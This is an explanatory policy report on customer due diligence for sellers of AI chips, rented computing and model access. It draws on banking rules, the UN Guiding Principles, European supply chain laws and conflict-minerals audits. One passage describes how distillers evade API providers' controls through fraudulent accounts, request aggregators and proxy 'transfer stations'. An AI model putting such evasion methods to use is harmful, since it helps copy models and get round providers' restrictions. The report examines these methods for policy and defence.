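# Know-your-customer checks for sellers of AI chips, cloud computing and model access

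## What a customer check is and why AI sellers are asked to make one

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is the steps a seller takes to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. Banks developed the practice to keep criminal money out of their accounts. In the past few years, governments, researchers and some technology companies have pressed for similar checks on buyers of three AI products: the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the computing power that cloud companies rent out from their data centres, and the models that developers offer over the internet.

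Governments ask sellers to check customers partly because they have few people to do it themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, even that would not fully make up the shortfall, and the most workable enforcement methods rely on private companies working alongside the agency. Sellers already deal with the customer, so they have a name, an order and a payment to start from.

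### The steps banks follow

In the United States, banks' duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act and the Customer Due Diligence Rule, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) adopted in 2016. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists what banks, brokers, mutual funds and some other firms have to do. A bank must first identify the customer and verify that identity against something besides the customer's own word. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, even through other companies. These include every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, and an individual who controls it. For example, if a second company wholly owns a shell company, and one woman owns 60 percent of the second company, the bank must identify her. The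 test has a gap, because five partners who each own 20 percent all fall below the threshold, and the bank then need only record whoever runs the firm.

The bank also has to understand the nature and purpose of the relationship so that it can build a risk profile. The later steps depend on this profile. For example, a bank that knows its customer is a bakery can see that a run of large transfers from abroad is odd. The bank monitors the account for as long as it is open and reports suspicious transactions to FinCEN.

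Bank customer checks are expensive and have a mixed record, but they are the most mature version of the idea. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) used them as the template for a check on cloud customers, which Microsoft had already called for in some form. The paper also shows that banks have support that AI sellers lack. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes common standards and names the countries that fail to meet them, and 166 national financial intelligence units share what they learn. By contrast, US antitrust law may restrict what two competing cloud companies can tell each other about a customer they both suspect.

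WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes three changes that FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026 to how banks collect ownership information. The most relevant here is how often they must collect it. Under the 2016 rule, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened another account. FinCEN lifted that requirement by an order in February 2026, so banks now collect the information once per customer and, as the law firm Troutman (2026) explains, update it only when risk or new information warrants. The proposal would write that relief into the rule. It would also confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and work authorisation where other risk factors justify it, and it would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place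 of a Social Security number. Both additions follow an executive order by President Trump. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

Bankers like the change in frequency. The American Bankers Association strongly supported the February order, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026), and WilmerHale sees little value in repeatedly asking the same customer for the same information. The 25 percent test and the duty to verify would both remain, but banks would lose an occasional chance to notice that a company has changed owners. This may not be a great loss for a bank, since it watches the account and may notice a change in other ways.

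In their 2023 proposal, Egan and Heim expected cloud companies to get ownership details easily because customers would already have them on hand for their banks. They also pointed to a new requirement that US-registered companies report their owners to FinCEN from January 2024. The administration has since eliminated most of that reporting, as Sanneh (2026) notes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*. AI sellers therefore have less help finding out who is behind an American shell company than Egan and Heim assumed.

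### Chips, rented computing and models

Unlike a bank account, which stays at the bank, an AI chip leaves the company that made it. Buyers get chips directly from designers such as Nvidia, from server makers such as Dell or Super Micro, or through distributors, which usually sell to many scattered resellers. Once a chip has left the exporter's control, its new owner can resell it, move it to another country or connect it to a larger cluster. Egan and Heim call export controls on chips blunt because nobody can take back an exported chip or control what it does. Nearly all of the checking on a chip buyer therefore has to happen before the sale. Avellar and Grunewald rate a thorough check, which uses software to search corporate filings for hidden links to barred companies, as moderately effective at keeping out buyers who use intermediaries, but of no use for ongoing monitoring.

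When computing is rented, the chips stay in the provider's data centre while the user may be anywhere, and the provider can restrict or cut off access. The provider knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour, but it knows much less about what the computing is for. Training a new model and running an existing one can both take huge amounts of computing, so usage alone may not distinguish them. Cloud companies also offer privacy as part of the service, and some have designed systems that make it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. A customer may also sublet its capacity to someone the provider has never heard of. Egan and Heim suggest that a provider could learn something about a customer's purpose without reading anyone's data, from the type of cluster the customer orders and how the chips are networked.

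A model reached through an application programming interface (API) stays on the provider's computers, and customers' software sends requests to it. The provider receives the full text of every request, which is more than a bank learns from a payment, but may still know almost nothing about who sent it. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies that copy American models. It describes two ways of hiding. Aggregators, which pass on requests from many users to many models, automatically obscure the data that would identify a user, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" gets requests past the providers' regional restrictions. Senders can also hide by spreading their requests across many accounts. The AI developer Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000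 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns it describes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would hardly stand out if someone looked at the accounts one by one.

### What the checks are meant to prevent

Export controls are the oldest reason for screening. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2026, prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, one of them an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips there in a scheme that used non-working replica servers to fool inspectors.

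Sellers also screen to keep their products away from people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026).

A more recent worry is the copying of models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of training its R1 and V3 models on the answers of American models.

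Another concern is repression, especially when the customer is a state. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes surveillance systems that users built to identify and monitor dissidents.

These reasons require different steps of the check. When the law bars a particular company from buying, the seller mostly needs to establish the customer's identity and ownership, whatever the customer plans to do with the chips. When the concern is repression, the seller needs to examine the end use, meaning what the customer intends to do with the product, because an interior ministry that buys computing power in its own name easily passes an identity check. To detect distillation, the seller needs to check both identity and use, because an ordinary business may have good reasons to send a great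 many requests, and a rival laboratory will not sign up under its own name.

### Checking backwards and checking forwards

Companies can check their suppliers (upstream due diligence), as when a clothing company asks where its cotton grew, or their customers (downstream due diligence), as when a server company asks where its machines are going. Governments mostly want AI sellers to check their customers. Most practical experience outside banking, though, comes from laws that made companies check their supply chains for minerals that finance armed groups and goods made with forced labour.

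Such laws take three forms, most easily told apart by what happens to a company that investigates and still does not know. Under a duty to disclose, the company must publish what it found. The US conflict minerals provision of 2010, for example, requires listed companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to report whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, and what they did to find out. A company that cannot tell can in practice say so and go on selling.

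Under a duty to follow a process, the company must show that it looked properly. France's duty of vigilance law of 2017 requires the largest French companies to write and carry out a plan for finding and preventing serious harm to people in their operations and supply chains. The bank rule also requires a process, in the form of written procedures "reasonably designed" to identify customers and their owners, so a bank with good procedures does not break the rule merely because a criminal fooled it.

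A ban with a presumption is much harsher on companies that lack information. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Congress passed in 2021, treats goods from the Xinjiang region of China as the product of forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise, so an importer who does not know how the goods were made loses the shipment. US chip controls combine a ban with something closer to a duty of process. They prohibit unlicensed sales to certain parties and places. For other sales, a red flag, meaning a suspicious fact about the customer or the order, obliges the exporter to ask more questions before going ahead.

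Checking who buys a product is difficult for much the same reason as checking who supplied the minerals or cotton in it. A phone maker knows the firm that sold it a component and perhaps the firm before that, just as a chip designer knows its distributor and perhaps the reseller. Beyond that, both depend on documents written by other people, some of whom have reasons to be vague. Avellar and Grunewald draw on this parallel when they propose that auditors follow a random sample of chips through the paperwork, from the manufacturer to the final data centre, much as certifiers trace sustainable commodities. Because evaders can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures, Avellar and Grunewald think the method would work mainly against those of low to moderate sophistication.

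The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the check is trying to establish. The field where cotton was grown is a past fact that forged papers can't change, and a laboratory can sometimes test the fibre. An end use lies in the future. A customer can tell the truth on the day of the order and then change its plans, owners or subtenants a month later, so that its answer is no longer correct. Tracing a product's origin can in principle be finished, but following a customer has no natural stopping point while the product still works.

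Sellers also have less commercial leverage over customers than manufacturers have over suppliers. A manufacturer can threaten to buy elsewhere, but a seller loses revenue whenever a check leads it to refuse a customer, who may then go to a rival that checks less carefully. If anything, then, the record of upstream laws overstates how well customer checks are likely to work.

In other respects AI sellers have the easier task. Ore from many mines is mixed in one furnace and can no longer be told apart, while each chip keeps its own serial number (though the replica servers in the Super Micro case also carried serial-number stickers). Cloud and API providers can also watch how a customer uses the product and cut it off, which buyers of minerals could never do. The lessons of minerals and cotton probably apply best to chips, which are physical goods that cross borders, and least well to models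 behind an API, where customs officers have no shipment to stop.

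## Deciding which customers need a closer look: human rights due diligence

A cloud company with a hundred thousand customers cannot investigate all of them, so it has to decide which ones to investigate first. Identity checks are not enough for this, because a police force or ministry that buys in its own name will pass them. The most developed method is in the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), the result of Ruggie's six years of work as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011.

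The Principles do not bind companies by themselves, but France, Germany and the EU have since turned parts of them into law. The Principles centre on human rights due diligence, a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people that is linked to its business. Unlike ordinary risk management, which covers risks to the company such as a fine or a bad headline, this process covers risks to other people, including those who have never heard of the company.

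### One order, step by step

Suppose a regional police force wants to rent computing power for three years to run face recognition on its street cameras. The force is genuine, appears on no sanctions list and can pay.

The provider first has to notice this order among all the others. Under the United Nations commentary on the Principles, a company with too many suppliers or clients to examine them all should start where the danger is greatest, judging by the client's circumstances and by the product or service itself. A police force that wants to identify people in the street comes near the top on both counts, and a bakery that wants to forecast bread sales comes near the bottom. To tell them apart, the provider needs just a sentence from every customer about what the computing is for, which a sign-up form that asks only for a name and a card number will not collect.

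The provider then works out whom the system could hurt and how, preferably before it signs anything. It needs to know whose faces are on the watchlist, who can add one, whether an officer needs a judge's permission, and what happens to a person after a match. It should also find out how the force has treated demonstrators and minorities. Under the Principles, it should consult the people who might be harmed or, where that is impossible, independent experts such as human rights defenders. In a country where critics of the police risk arrest, the provider will probably have to rely on the experts. Suppose it finds two main dangers: officers may stop the wrong people, and the force may use the system to track people who go to protests.

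The next step is to rank these by severity, which the Principles measure by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose the cameras see 500,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matches one in 100,000. Officers would get five false alerts a day, or about 1,800 a year, but could correct most of them on the spot by checking an identity card. Tracking protesters might be less likely and affect only a few hundred people, but it could lead to torture in custody, which nobody can undo, so the provider should deal with that danger first. The order matters because more accurate software would reduce false alerts but also make the system better at finding protesters.

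What the provider must do about these dangers depends on its part in them. The Principles distinguish between a company that causes a harm, one that contributes to it, and one whose product or service is directly linked to it through a business relationship. Here the police would cause the harm. A provider that only rents out standard machines would be linked to it, while one whose engineers tuned the software to sort faces by ethnicity would very likely be contributing. In a 2017 letter about banks, the UN human rights office advised that a linked firm that knows of a continuing abuse and does nothing reasonable about it may eventually count as contributing.

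A company that causes a harm has to stop causing it. One that contributes to a harm has to end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the wrongdoer does, to reduce the harm that remains. A company that is only linked to a harm should use whatever leverage it has and, if that is too little, try to get more, for example by acting together with other providers. The cloud company has the most leverage before it signs, when it can still write terms into the contract that limit searches to missing people and suspects in serious crimes, ban use at demonstrations, require a log of every search, and let it suspend the service. If the force refuses, the provider should consider turning the order down.

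If problems start later, the provider should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether doing so would hurt people. The commentary makes some allowance for crucial relationships, which supply something essential that the company cannot get elsewhere. A single police customer would hardly fit that definition for a cloud company.

Once the system is running, the provider has to track whether its conditions work. It could ask the force for the number of alerts, the share that were wrong and the reason for each search, but the force would be reporting on itself. The Principles therefore also call for outside feedback, including from the people affected, and a complaints address for residents is probably the cheapest way to get it. Where there is a risk of severe harm, the provider should also report formally on how it is addressing that risk, in enough detail for outsiders to judge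 the response but without endangering anyone or breaching legitimate confidentiality. Police contracts often contain secrecy clauses, so the provider also has to settle what it can report before signing.

The last step is remedy. A provider that caused or contributed to a wrongful arrest should help to put it right, for instance by compensating the person. A provider that was merely linked to the arrest has no such responsibility under the Principles, although it may choose to help. Every provider therefore has a financial reason to describe itself as merely linked, and under the Principles the company itself makes the first judgement about its role.

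### Guidance on surveillance buyers

In voluntary guidance of September 2020, the US State Department (2020) adapted this method to sales of surveillance products and services to foreign governments. It advises sellers to examine the human rights record of the agency that will use the product, the laws that govern the agency, and any resellers involved, and then to limit the remaining risk through contract terms and technical measures. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2020) expected the guidance to be most useful for sales that need no US export authorisation, since no official examines those. The department's 2019 draft already covered items with intended or unintended surveillance capabilities, a description broad enough to include rented computing.

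In comments on the draft, ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued that many companies are not equipped to judge whether a foreign agency is likely to violate human rights, and asked the department for more help. This is a fair point about a small software firm with one overseas enquiry, but it is less convincing for the largest chip and cloud companies, which already employ people to screen customers for sanctions and export controls. Judging a foreign agency is also not always hard, because much is public about how the police behave in most of the countries that raise concern.

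In 2019 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, thought checks by individual sellers were not enough and called for a moratorium on the sale and transfer of private surveillance tools until governments had put human rights safeguards in place.

### How far the law covers customers

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law applies to companies that, counting subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide if the head office is French. Each company must publish a plan covering its own activities, those of companies it controls, and those of subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an established relationship, but not those of its customers. OVHcloud, the best-known French cloud company, has around 3,000 employees, so by that count it falls outside the law anyway.

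A Paris court has nevertheless applied the law to emissions from customers' use of a company's products. A group of associations and the City of Paris sued the oil company TotalEnergies over its plan, and on 25 June 2026 the court held that the law covers climate risks, according to its press release, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026). Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the court gave the company six months to add the emissions from customers' use to its risk map, along with measures to prevent or reduce them. The court relied on TotalEnergies' own published reports as evidence that managing these emissions was feasible. Other companies may conclude from this that it is safer to publish less about their customers.

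TotalEnergies announced its appeal on 27 July, arguing that the law does not apply to consumers' use of its products, according to La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026). NYU Stern's commentary *TotalEnergies* (2026) suggests that the reasoning could extend to any company whose customers generate significant emissions with its products. Extending it to AI would take another step. Oil produces emissions every time a customer burns it as intended, so the seller can work out the harm from its sales figures, whereas rented computing does harm only if a particular customer chooses to use it that way. A French judge could still find that a police order for face recognition carried an obvious risk, but the TotalEnergies judgment does not settle the question.

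Germany's supply chain act, which took effect in 2023 and has covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany since 2024, does less for people harmed by a company's customers. Its definition of the supply chain extends to delivery to the end customer, but its duties concern a company's own operations and its suppliers, not what the customer does after delivery.

The German government has also been cutting back enforcement of its supply chain law before changing it. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill that would abolish the annual reports companies must file and, according to heise online's *Ministry of Economic Affairs effectively abolishes supply chain law*, nine of the thirteen grounds for a fine. The economics ministry then told the regulator, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), to immediately stop reviewing reports and drop pending cases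 on those nine grounds. BAFA switched off its online reporting form on 7 November 2025, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). The Bundestag, the German parliament, debated the bill in January 2026 but had not voted on it by 19 August. On that date, ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that BAFA had filled 83 of the 101 posts in its supply chain department, that only 38 of those people were working on supply chain checks, and that two people were running all eight of the department's units.

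In July 2026 the governing parties also agreed to copy the new EU rules exactly into German law. This would leave about 150 companies under the law, according to van Rinsum (2026), *Reformpaket der Koalition*. The lawyer Grabosch (2026), *Umsetzung der Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, an opinion for an alliance of campaign groups, argues that European and international law limit how far Germany may weaken its existing act, and that the EU's own cuts might be open to challenge on the same ground.

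Those cuts came in the Omnibus I directive, which took effect on 18 March 2026 and rewrote much of the EU's 2024 due diligence directive. According to the German government's page CSR in Deutschland, the revised directive covers EU companies with at least 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, and non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. The thresholds for EU companies had been 1,000 employees and €450 million. The EU also capped fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover and dropped the EU-wide rules on civil liability and the duty to draw up climate transition plans. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to the Belgian law firm Eubelius.

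Non-EU companies face no employee threshold, so Microsoft, Amazon and Google will all be covered. This changes very little for their customers, because the directive's definition of a company's "chain of activities" leaves most customers out. The chain includes nearly everything that goes into a product or service, but on the customer side it includes only businesses that distribute, transport or store the company's product on its behalf. It therefore includes a distributor that ships servers for a manufacturer, but not the police force that uses them. For services, the chain has no customer side, so it excludes customers who rent computing or use models through an API.

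The directive also makes an exception for products under export control. Once a government has authorised the export, the chain of activities that the company must check no longer includes even the product's distribution, transport and storage. This is presumably because the licensing authority has already checked the buyer, so a second check by the company would duplicate the first. But the authority assesses the buyer when the company applies for a licence, whereas human rights due diligence is supposed to continue for as long as the relationship does. The directive therefore requires the least from sellers of these products, even though governments worry most about who buys them.

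The EU's export control regulation of 2021 fills a small part of this gap. If an exporter's own due diligence shows that unlisted surveillance equipment is meant for internal repression or serious human rights violations, the exporter must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. This downstream duty applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data, which excludes general-purpose AI chips. The exporter also has to report only what it has found out.

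### What four sets of sellers knew

With so little law on the subject, the best evidence about downstream checks comes from journalists and campaigners. Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American maker of laboratory equipment, sold DNA analysis machines to the police in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have detained Uyghurs on a vast scale. Human Rights Watch asked Thermo Fisher about the sales in 2017, so the company knew of the allegation by then. It answered that it could not monitor the use of everything it made. In February 2019 it announced that it would stop selling human identification technology in Xinjiang.

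In June 2021 the New York Times reported, based on Chinese procurement documents, that police there were still buying the company's equipment through Chinese firms. Thermo Fisher replied that it sold through authorised distributors and had a process to prevent such sales. By the start of 2024 it had also stopped selling the same products in Tibet. Its first decision to end sales had evidently not been enough to control resellers, although it did force the police to buy through intermediaries.

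Intel and Nvidia were further from their end user. In November 2020 the New York Times described a computing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, that used their chips to process police surveillance footage. The Chinese firm Sugon had built the centre. In June 2019, some three years after it opened, the US government put Sugon on the Commerce Entity List, its list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. Both chipmakers said that they had been unaware of any misuse. This may well be true, since a chip designer sees little beyond its direct buyer, but it is a weak defence under the Principles, where the test is whether the company looked for misuse. Sugon was a well-known supplier to the Chinese state, so it would have been natural to ask where its largest machines were going.

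In September 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation into what American technology companies had sold to Chinese police over more than two decades. It drew on leaked emails, company and government papers and procurement records, and reported that IBM had worked with a Chinese defence contractor in 2009 on the design of a national policing system. Several companies had explicitly marketed their products to the police, so they almost certainly knew the end use. IBM replied that it had no knowledge of abuse of its older systems and that any abuse would be outside its control. Nvidia said that it does not make surveillance systems and does not work with the police in China. Companies also said that they had complied with export law, and much of the trade does seem to have been legal at the time. A court would ask whether the sales were legal, but a company following the Principles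 would also have to ask what the police were likely to do with the system.

Microsoft's case is the closest to the imagined police order, because Microsoft still controlled the product. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in bulk on Microsoft's cloud. That May, Microsoft had reviewed its work with the Israeli military and found no evidence that the military used its products to harm people in Gaza. It opened a second review within days of the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, and had disabled some services to the unit.

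The second review took about seven weeks. Smith said that Microsoft had not read the customer's data and had relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. The May review could in principle have used the same kind of records, which suggests that it lacked a specific question to investigate. Withdrawing service also had limited effect. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out soon after the first story and planned to use another American provider.

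### Does ranking customers direct effort or produce paperwork?

Ranking business partners by risk lets a company give the dangerous ones extra attention. A company afraid of missing something can instead send the same questionnaire to every partner, as many German companies did once their supply chain act took effect. Small suppliers filled in many forms, while the dangerous ones got no extra attention. In February 2025 BAFA published answers to common questions about working according to risk (Noerr, 2025). The EU has moved in the same direction. *EU Sustainability Omnibus I*, a summary by the law firm MoFo, describes the revised directive's due diligence as risk-based, and a company now starts with a scoping exercise using information it can reasonably get before it examines anything in depth.

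Critics reply that a company that does its own ranking can produce a respectable document that changes nothing. The first French judgment on the merits of a vigilance plan supports them. In December 2023 the Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to redo its risk map because the map was too general to show where the company should act first, and an appeal court upheld the order in June 2025. Under a purely voluntary scheme, nobody could have ordered the company to redo it.

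A paper before the German Bundestag, citing the report for 2024 by the regulator BAFA, counts 290 complaints and 851 checks that BAFA opened on its own initiative, with a large majority of companies doing well or very well. Over roughly the same period, *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, by the Protestant aid agency Brot für die Welt, found hardly any effective remedy for the people who complained. Both findings can be true because BAFA graded companies on whether they had carried out their duties, which a company can do without making any worker better off. Anyone who grades AI sellers on their customer checks will also be tempted to grade procedures rather than results, because procedures are much easier to inspect.

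Studies of the effects of Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) are inconclusive. *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG)?* (2025), a leaflet from the German development ministry (BMZ), reports a survey in which only 8 percent of companies saw a need to reduce the due diligence duties. That is hard to reconcile with the political campaign against the act, although companies that answer surveys on sustainable purchasing probably support it more than most.

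On the other side, iwd, the news service of an employer-funded economic institute, reports that German goods imports from developing countries fell by 22 percent in 2023, the act's first year, and attributes part of the fall to the law. The drop alone is poor evidence of this, as all German imports fell by about a tenth that year while energy prices came down from their 2022 peak. But the law could plausibly have contributed, because a company that ranks risk by country may find it cheaper to leave a high-risk country than to investigate anyone in it. A cloud provider could likewise drop every customer from a poor country with a bad government, including human rights groups.

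The four downstream cases seem to be stronger evidence against ranking customers than any of these figures. A police bureau in Xinjiang and a signals intelligence unit are among the easiest customers to rank, yet outsiders exposed each case. But the cases are a biased sample, because a sale that a company quietly declines rarely becomes a news story. Smith described two such refusals in April 2019. Microsoft had turned down a Californian sheriff's department that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, because the software would have led officers to stop too many innocent women and people from minorities. It had also declined to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country it considered unfree. In both cases the buyer had openly stated the purpose, and the company could foresee the harm from the order itself.

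Ranking seems to work reasonably well for orders like those and badly when the customer's purpose is hidden. An intelligence unit may have one subscription within a defence ministry account that also covers payroll and email, and a chip designer may see only a distributor's name. Asking more questions at the time of sale would help a little, but a provider would probably learn more about accounts it has already ranked as high-risk by giving employees, journalists and the people affected a way to report misuse, and by reopening the assessment when they do.

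## Choosing where in the chain to check: conflict minerals

Ranking customers works best when the risky ones deal with the company directly. Often the risky party is several firms away, and somebody has to decide which stage in between to check. Electronics makers have faced this question about their suppliers since 2010. Their products contain tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, some of it from the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups tax miners and traders. A manufacturer may have about a thousand suppliers in many tiers. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a Congolese official's figure of 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these metals. The metal passes from the mines to the manufacturers through a small number of smelters and refiners. The industry does much of its checking at this stage, which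 GAO calls a choke point.

### What the American rule requires

The American disclosure duty comes from section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. Congress hoped that publicity would reduce the armed groups' income. It left the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of listed companies, which set out the procedure in its final rule, *Conflict Minerals* (2012). Companies filed their first reports in 2014.

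A listed company that makes servers first determines whether any of the four metals is necessary to the product. Servers meet this test because they have tantalum in the capacitors, tin in the solder, gold on the connectors and tungsten inside the chips. A company that pays a contractor to build its servers has to go through the same steps.

Next, the company makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to find out whether the metals may have come from Congo or one of the nine countries that bordered it when the SEC wrote the rule, or whether they came from scrap. The SEC did not prescribe a method, but the inquiry must be reasonably designed and made in good faith. In practice, the company sends its suppliers a standard questionnaire, they send it to theirs, and so on until a supplier names a smelter. The company may then rely on a reasonably reliable statement that the smelter's ore came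 from elsewhere. Under the SEC's explanation of the rule, one reason to believe such a statement is that a recognised industry group has found the smelter conflict-free.

If the company has reason to believe the metal may have come from the region, and not from scrap, it must carry out due diligence on where the metal came from and who handled it. Nearly all companies follow guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The guidance has five steps: set up a management system, identify the risks, respond to them, have independent auditors examine the smelters, and report every year. The company then publishes a conflict minerals report.

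As adopted, the rule also required companies to say publicly which of their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to say this violated the First Amendment. The court left most of the rule standing. SEC staff then advised companies that they need not label their products, and that their report needed an outside audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, seven submitted such an audit.

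After the final judgment in April 2017, the SEC's staff went further and said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the description of their due diligence. Their statement does not bind the commissioners, but it was still in effect for the reports due in June 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). According to another law firm's note, Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?*, most companies kept filing the full report, partly because it was unclear how to apply the statement. The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. Mergers and companies leaving the stock market account for some of the fall, and some companies may have concluded that the SEC would not enforce the rule against them.

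The EU instead put the duty on companies that import the ores and metals themselves. Its 2017 regulation, which has applied in full since January 2021, covers importers above certain volumes. The European Commission expected it to apply directly to between 600 and 1,000 of them. These firms are close to the smelters, or are smelters, so they have a better chance than a phone maker of finding out where the metal came from. However, the regulation does not cover metal that enters the EU inside a finished phone or server.

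### Why the audits settled on smelters

The smelter is the last place where a laboratory can examine the ore and somebody may still have papers for each bag, because the furnace mixes ore from different mines. There are also relatively few smelters. The European Commission put the number of smelters and refiners of all four metals at about 500 worldwide. Smelters buy the ore, so they can ask their suppliers for documents and refuse ore that comes without them.

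The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, runs the main audit programme, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP). Its auditors examine a smelter's purchasing records and procedures, and the programme lists the smelters that pass. A manufacturer can then compare the list with the smelters its suppliers have named. An estimated 79 percent of companies that filed in 2023 used data from a programme of this kind. One audit of a smelter can serve hundreds of manufacturers that would otherwise each have to send someone.

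The smelter, however, may be thousands of kilometres from the mine and has to rely on others for information about it. Much of this information comes from tagging schemes. The best known is ITSCI, which the tin and tantalum industries set up around 2010. Government agents fasten a numbered tag to each bag of ore at an approved mine, and the number goes with the bag to the exporter. ITSCI also records incidents, such as soldiers at a mine or a bag with a suspicious weight, and warns its members about them. The smelter can show these records to its auditor, who can't practically visit the mine. A programme that looks very concentrated from the manufacturer's side therefore depends on many officials at remote mines, often poorly paid, to tag the bags correctly.

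### What companies found out

GAO estimated the results each year from a random sample of filings. Of the companies that carried out due diligence, 67 percent could not confirm where their minerals came from in 2015, according to GAO (2016). The figure was 53 percent in 2022, according to the 2023 edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals*, and 62 percent in 2023. The estimates for single years can be off by as much as ten percentage points, so they show no clear trend. Companies did get better at the preliminary inquiry, with about 49 percent reaching a provisional answer about the country of origin in 2015 and about 63 percent in 2023.

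Congress wanted companies to find out whether their minerals financed armed groups. In 2015, 97 percent of the companies that carried out due diligence could not tell. In GAO's sample for 2023, 15 percent said they could, and all of them reported that their minerals had not benefited armed groups, although UN experts were reporting at the time that armed groups were taking money from the trade.

Problems with the questionnaires explain some of this. In 2023, 42 percent of the companies that surveyed their suppliers did not get replies from every supplier, and 43 percent of all filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers list every smelter behind all their products, including products the customer never bought. Smelters regard the origin of their ore as a trade secret, so audit programmes often pass on only a risk category, or one combined list of countries for all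 the smelters they audit. A manufacturer can therefore comply with the rule and still not know which country its tantalum came from.

The SEC expected this to cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year afterward. Manufacturers had predicted far more. A later survey by Tulane University and the software company Assent estimated that the first round of filings, in 2014, cost about $709 million, or roughly $546,000 per company. The SEC's total was too high mainly because it expected about 6,000 companies to file, and only 1,321 did. Its estimate works out to $500,000 to $670,000 per expected filer, which is close to the survey's figure, though the comparison is rough because the SEC also counted some costs to suppliers. Two thirds of the filers in that first year could not say, even provisionally, whether their minerals might have come from the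 region.

### Tagged ore from the wrong mines

In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that ITSCI had allowed ore from unapproved mines in the Kivu provinces of eastern Congo, including some mines controlled by armed groups, to be tagged as if it came from approved ones. ITSCI denied that its scheme had laundered minerals on a massive scale, and has since objected that the investigation relied partly on information from the early 2010s.

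The system faced a much harder test in April 2024, when the M23, a rebel group that Rwanda supports, captured the mines around Rubaya, which supply about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. ITSCI had stopped tagging there the previous December. If the system worked, the coltan (tantalum ore) from Rubaya should have become very difficult to sell, but traders took it across the border to Rwanda. UN experts estimated that they moved more than 120 tonnes a month between May and October 2024, and that M23 was earning about $800,000 a month from taxes on coltan. By mid-2025 the experts were describing smuggling at "unprecedented levels", with the looted ore mixed into Rwandan production (Bloomberg, *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*). In September 2026 Amnesty International described M23 fighters abusing miners and trafficking gold and coltan to Rwanda (allAfrica,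 *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026).

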